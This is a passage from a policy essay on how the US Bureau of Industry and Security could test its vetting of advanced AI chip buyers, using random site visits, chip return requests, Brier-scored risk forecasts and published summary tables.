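Vetting also creates liability, because prosecutors can charge a buyer that lies on a form. The Singapore prosecutions, for example, rest on alleged false statements to suppliers. A declaration can therefore be useful even if nobody who read it could tell that it was false. This is a reason to collect signed declarations, but not to believe that a customer with a "low" rating is safe. If liability is the main benefit, BIS should focus on getting specific promises from people and companies it can take action against, and rely less on predicting who will keep them.

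### Tests that BIS could run

BIS could test its vetting by visiting a random sample of advanced-chip buyers, including those it considers safe. A tenth of its yearly checks would be 184 visits, slightly more than one officer now averages in a year. If all 184 found no diversion, and the officers could recognise a diverter, BIS could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6% of such customers were diverting. If it found several diverters among customers it had rated low-risk, it would know that its ratings needed improving.

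The drawback is that officers would spend those days visiting customers nobody suspects. BIS has already resisted a related recommendation from the inspector general, that it work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS answered that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush their visits to meet a target. That is a reasonable concern about quotas, but a random sample changes who receives some of the visits and need not increase their number.

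Staff other than BIS officers could do part of the work. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks that they think governments and companies could introduce within about a year. An auditor could pick chips at random and trace each one through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records, or visit a site and look for a random sample of serial numbers. The exporter could also ask a customer at short notice to return particular chips. A customer that had already sold them could not comply, and the exporter's laboratory would detect a replica even if it had the right label.

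Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits and return requests as highly effective, identity checks on customers as moderately effective, and document tracing as the least effective of these, because people can forge documents. They also suggest that BIS accredit outside auditors, which it does not do now. These checks are meant to catch violations, but they would also measure how good the vetting was if BIS applied them to randomly chosen customers and recorded the results alongside the original ratings.

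The ratings themselves need to be more informative than "low". Before approving Selasih Compute, an official could write down a probability, say 3%, that it will divert chips within three years. BIS would seal the estimate and compare it with what inspectors found. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of:

(estimated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the customer diverted chips and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. If 5% of customers divert, an official who writes 5% for everyone scores 0.0475. That forecast is right on average but does not distinguish between customers. A colleague who writes 17% for a fifth of the customers and 2% for the rest, and is right about both groups, scores about 0.0439. The improvement is small because diverters are rare, so BIS would need several years of results to tell the two officials apart. BIS could also weight the score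 by the number of chips, since a mistake about a buyer of 100,000 does more damage than one about a buyer of 100.

BIS could ask NVIDIA and AMD for probabilities too, and score those separately. An exporter currently loses nothing by calling every customer low-risk. If BIS reviewed exporters with poor scores more closely, exporters would have a reason to tell it which customers they were unsure about.

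Finally, BIS could publish totals. A recent law, summarised in Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, requires it to send congressional committees a yearly report on its end-use checks and on certain licence applications involving listed companies. The committees could already have asked for this information, and the law does not make it public. A useful public table would need only a few columns: the rating before approval, the number of customers with that rating, how many of them BIS checked at random, and the results. The table would not name companies, but China has only about two dozen approved buyers, so a reader might still guess which one had failed a check. To prevent this, BIS would have to combine results across countries or wait until it had several years of them.
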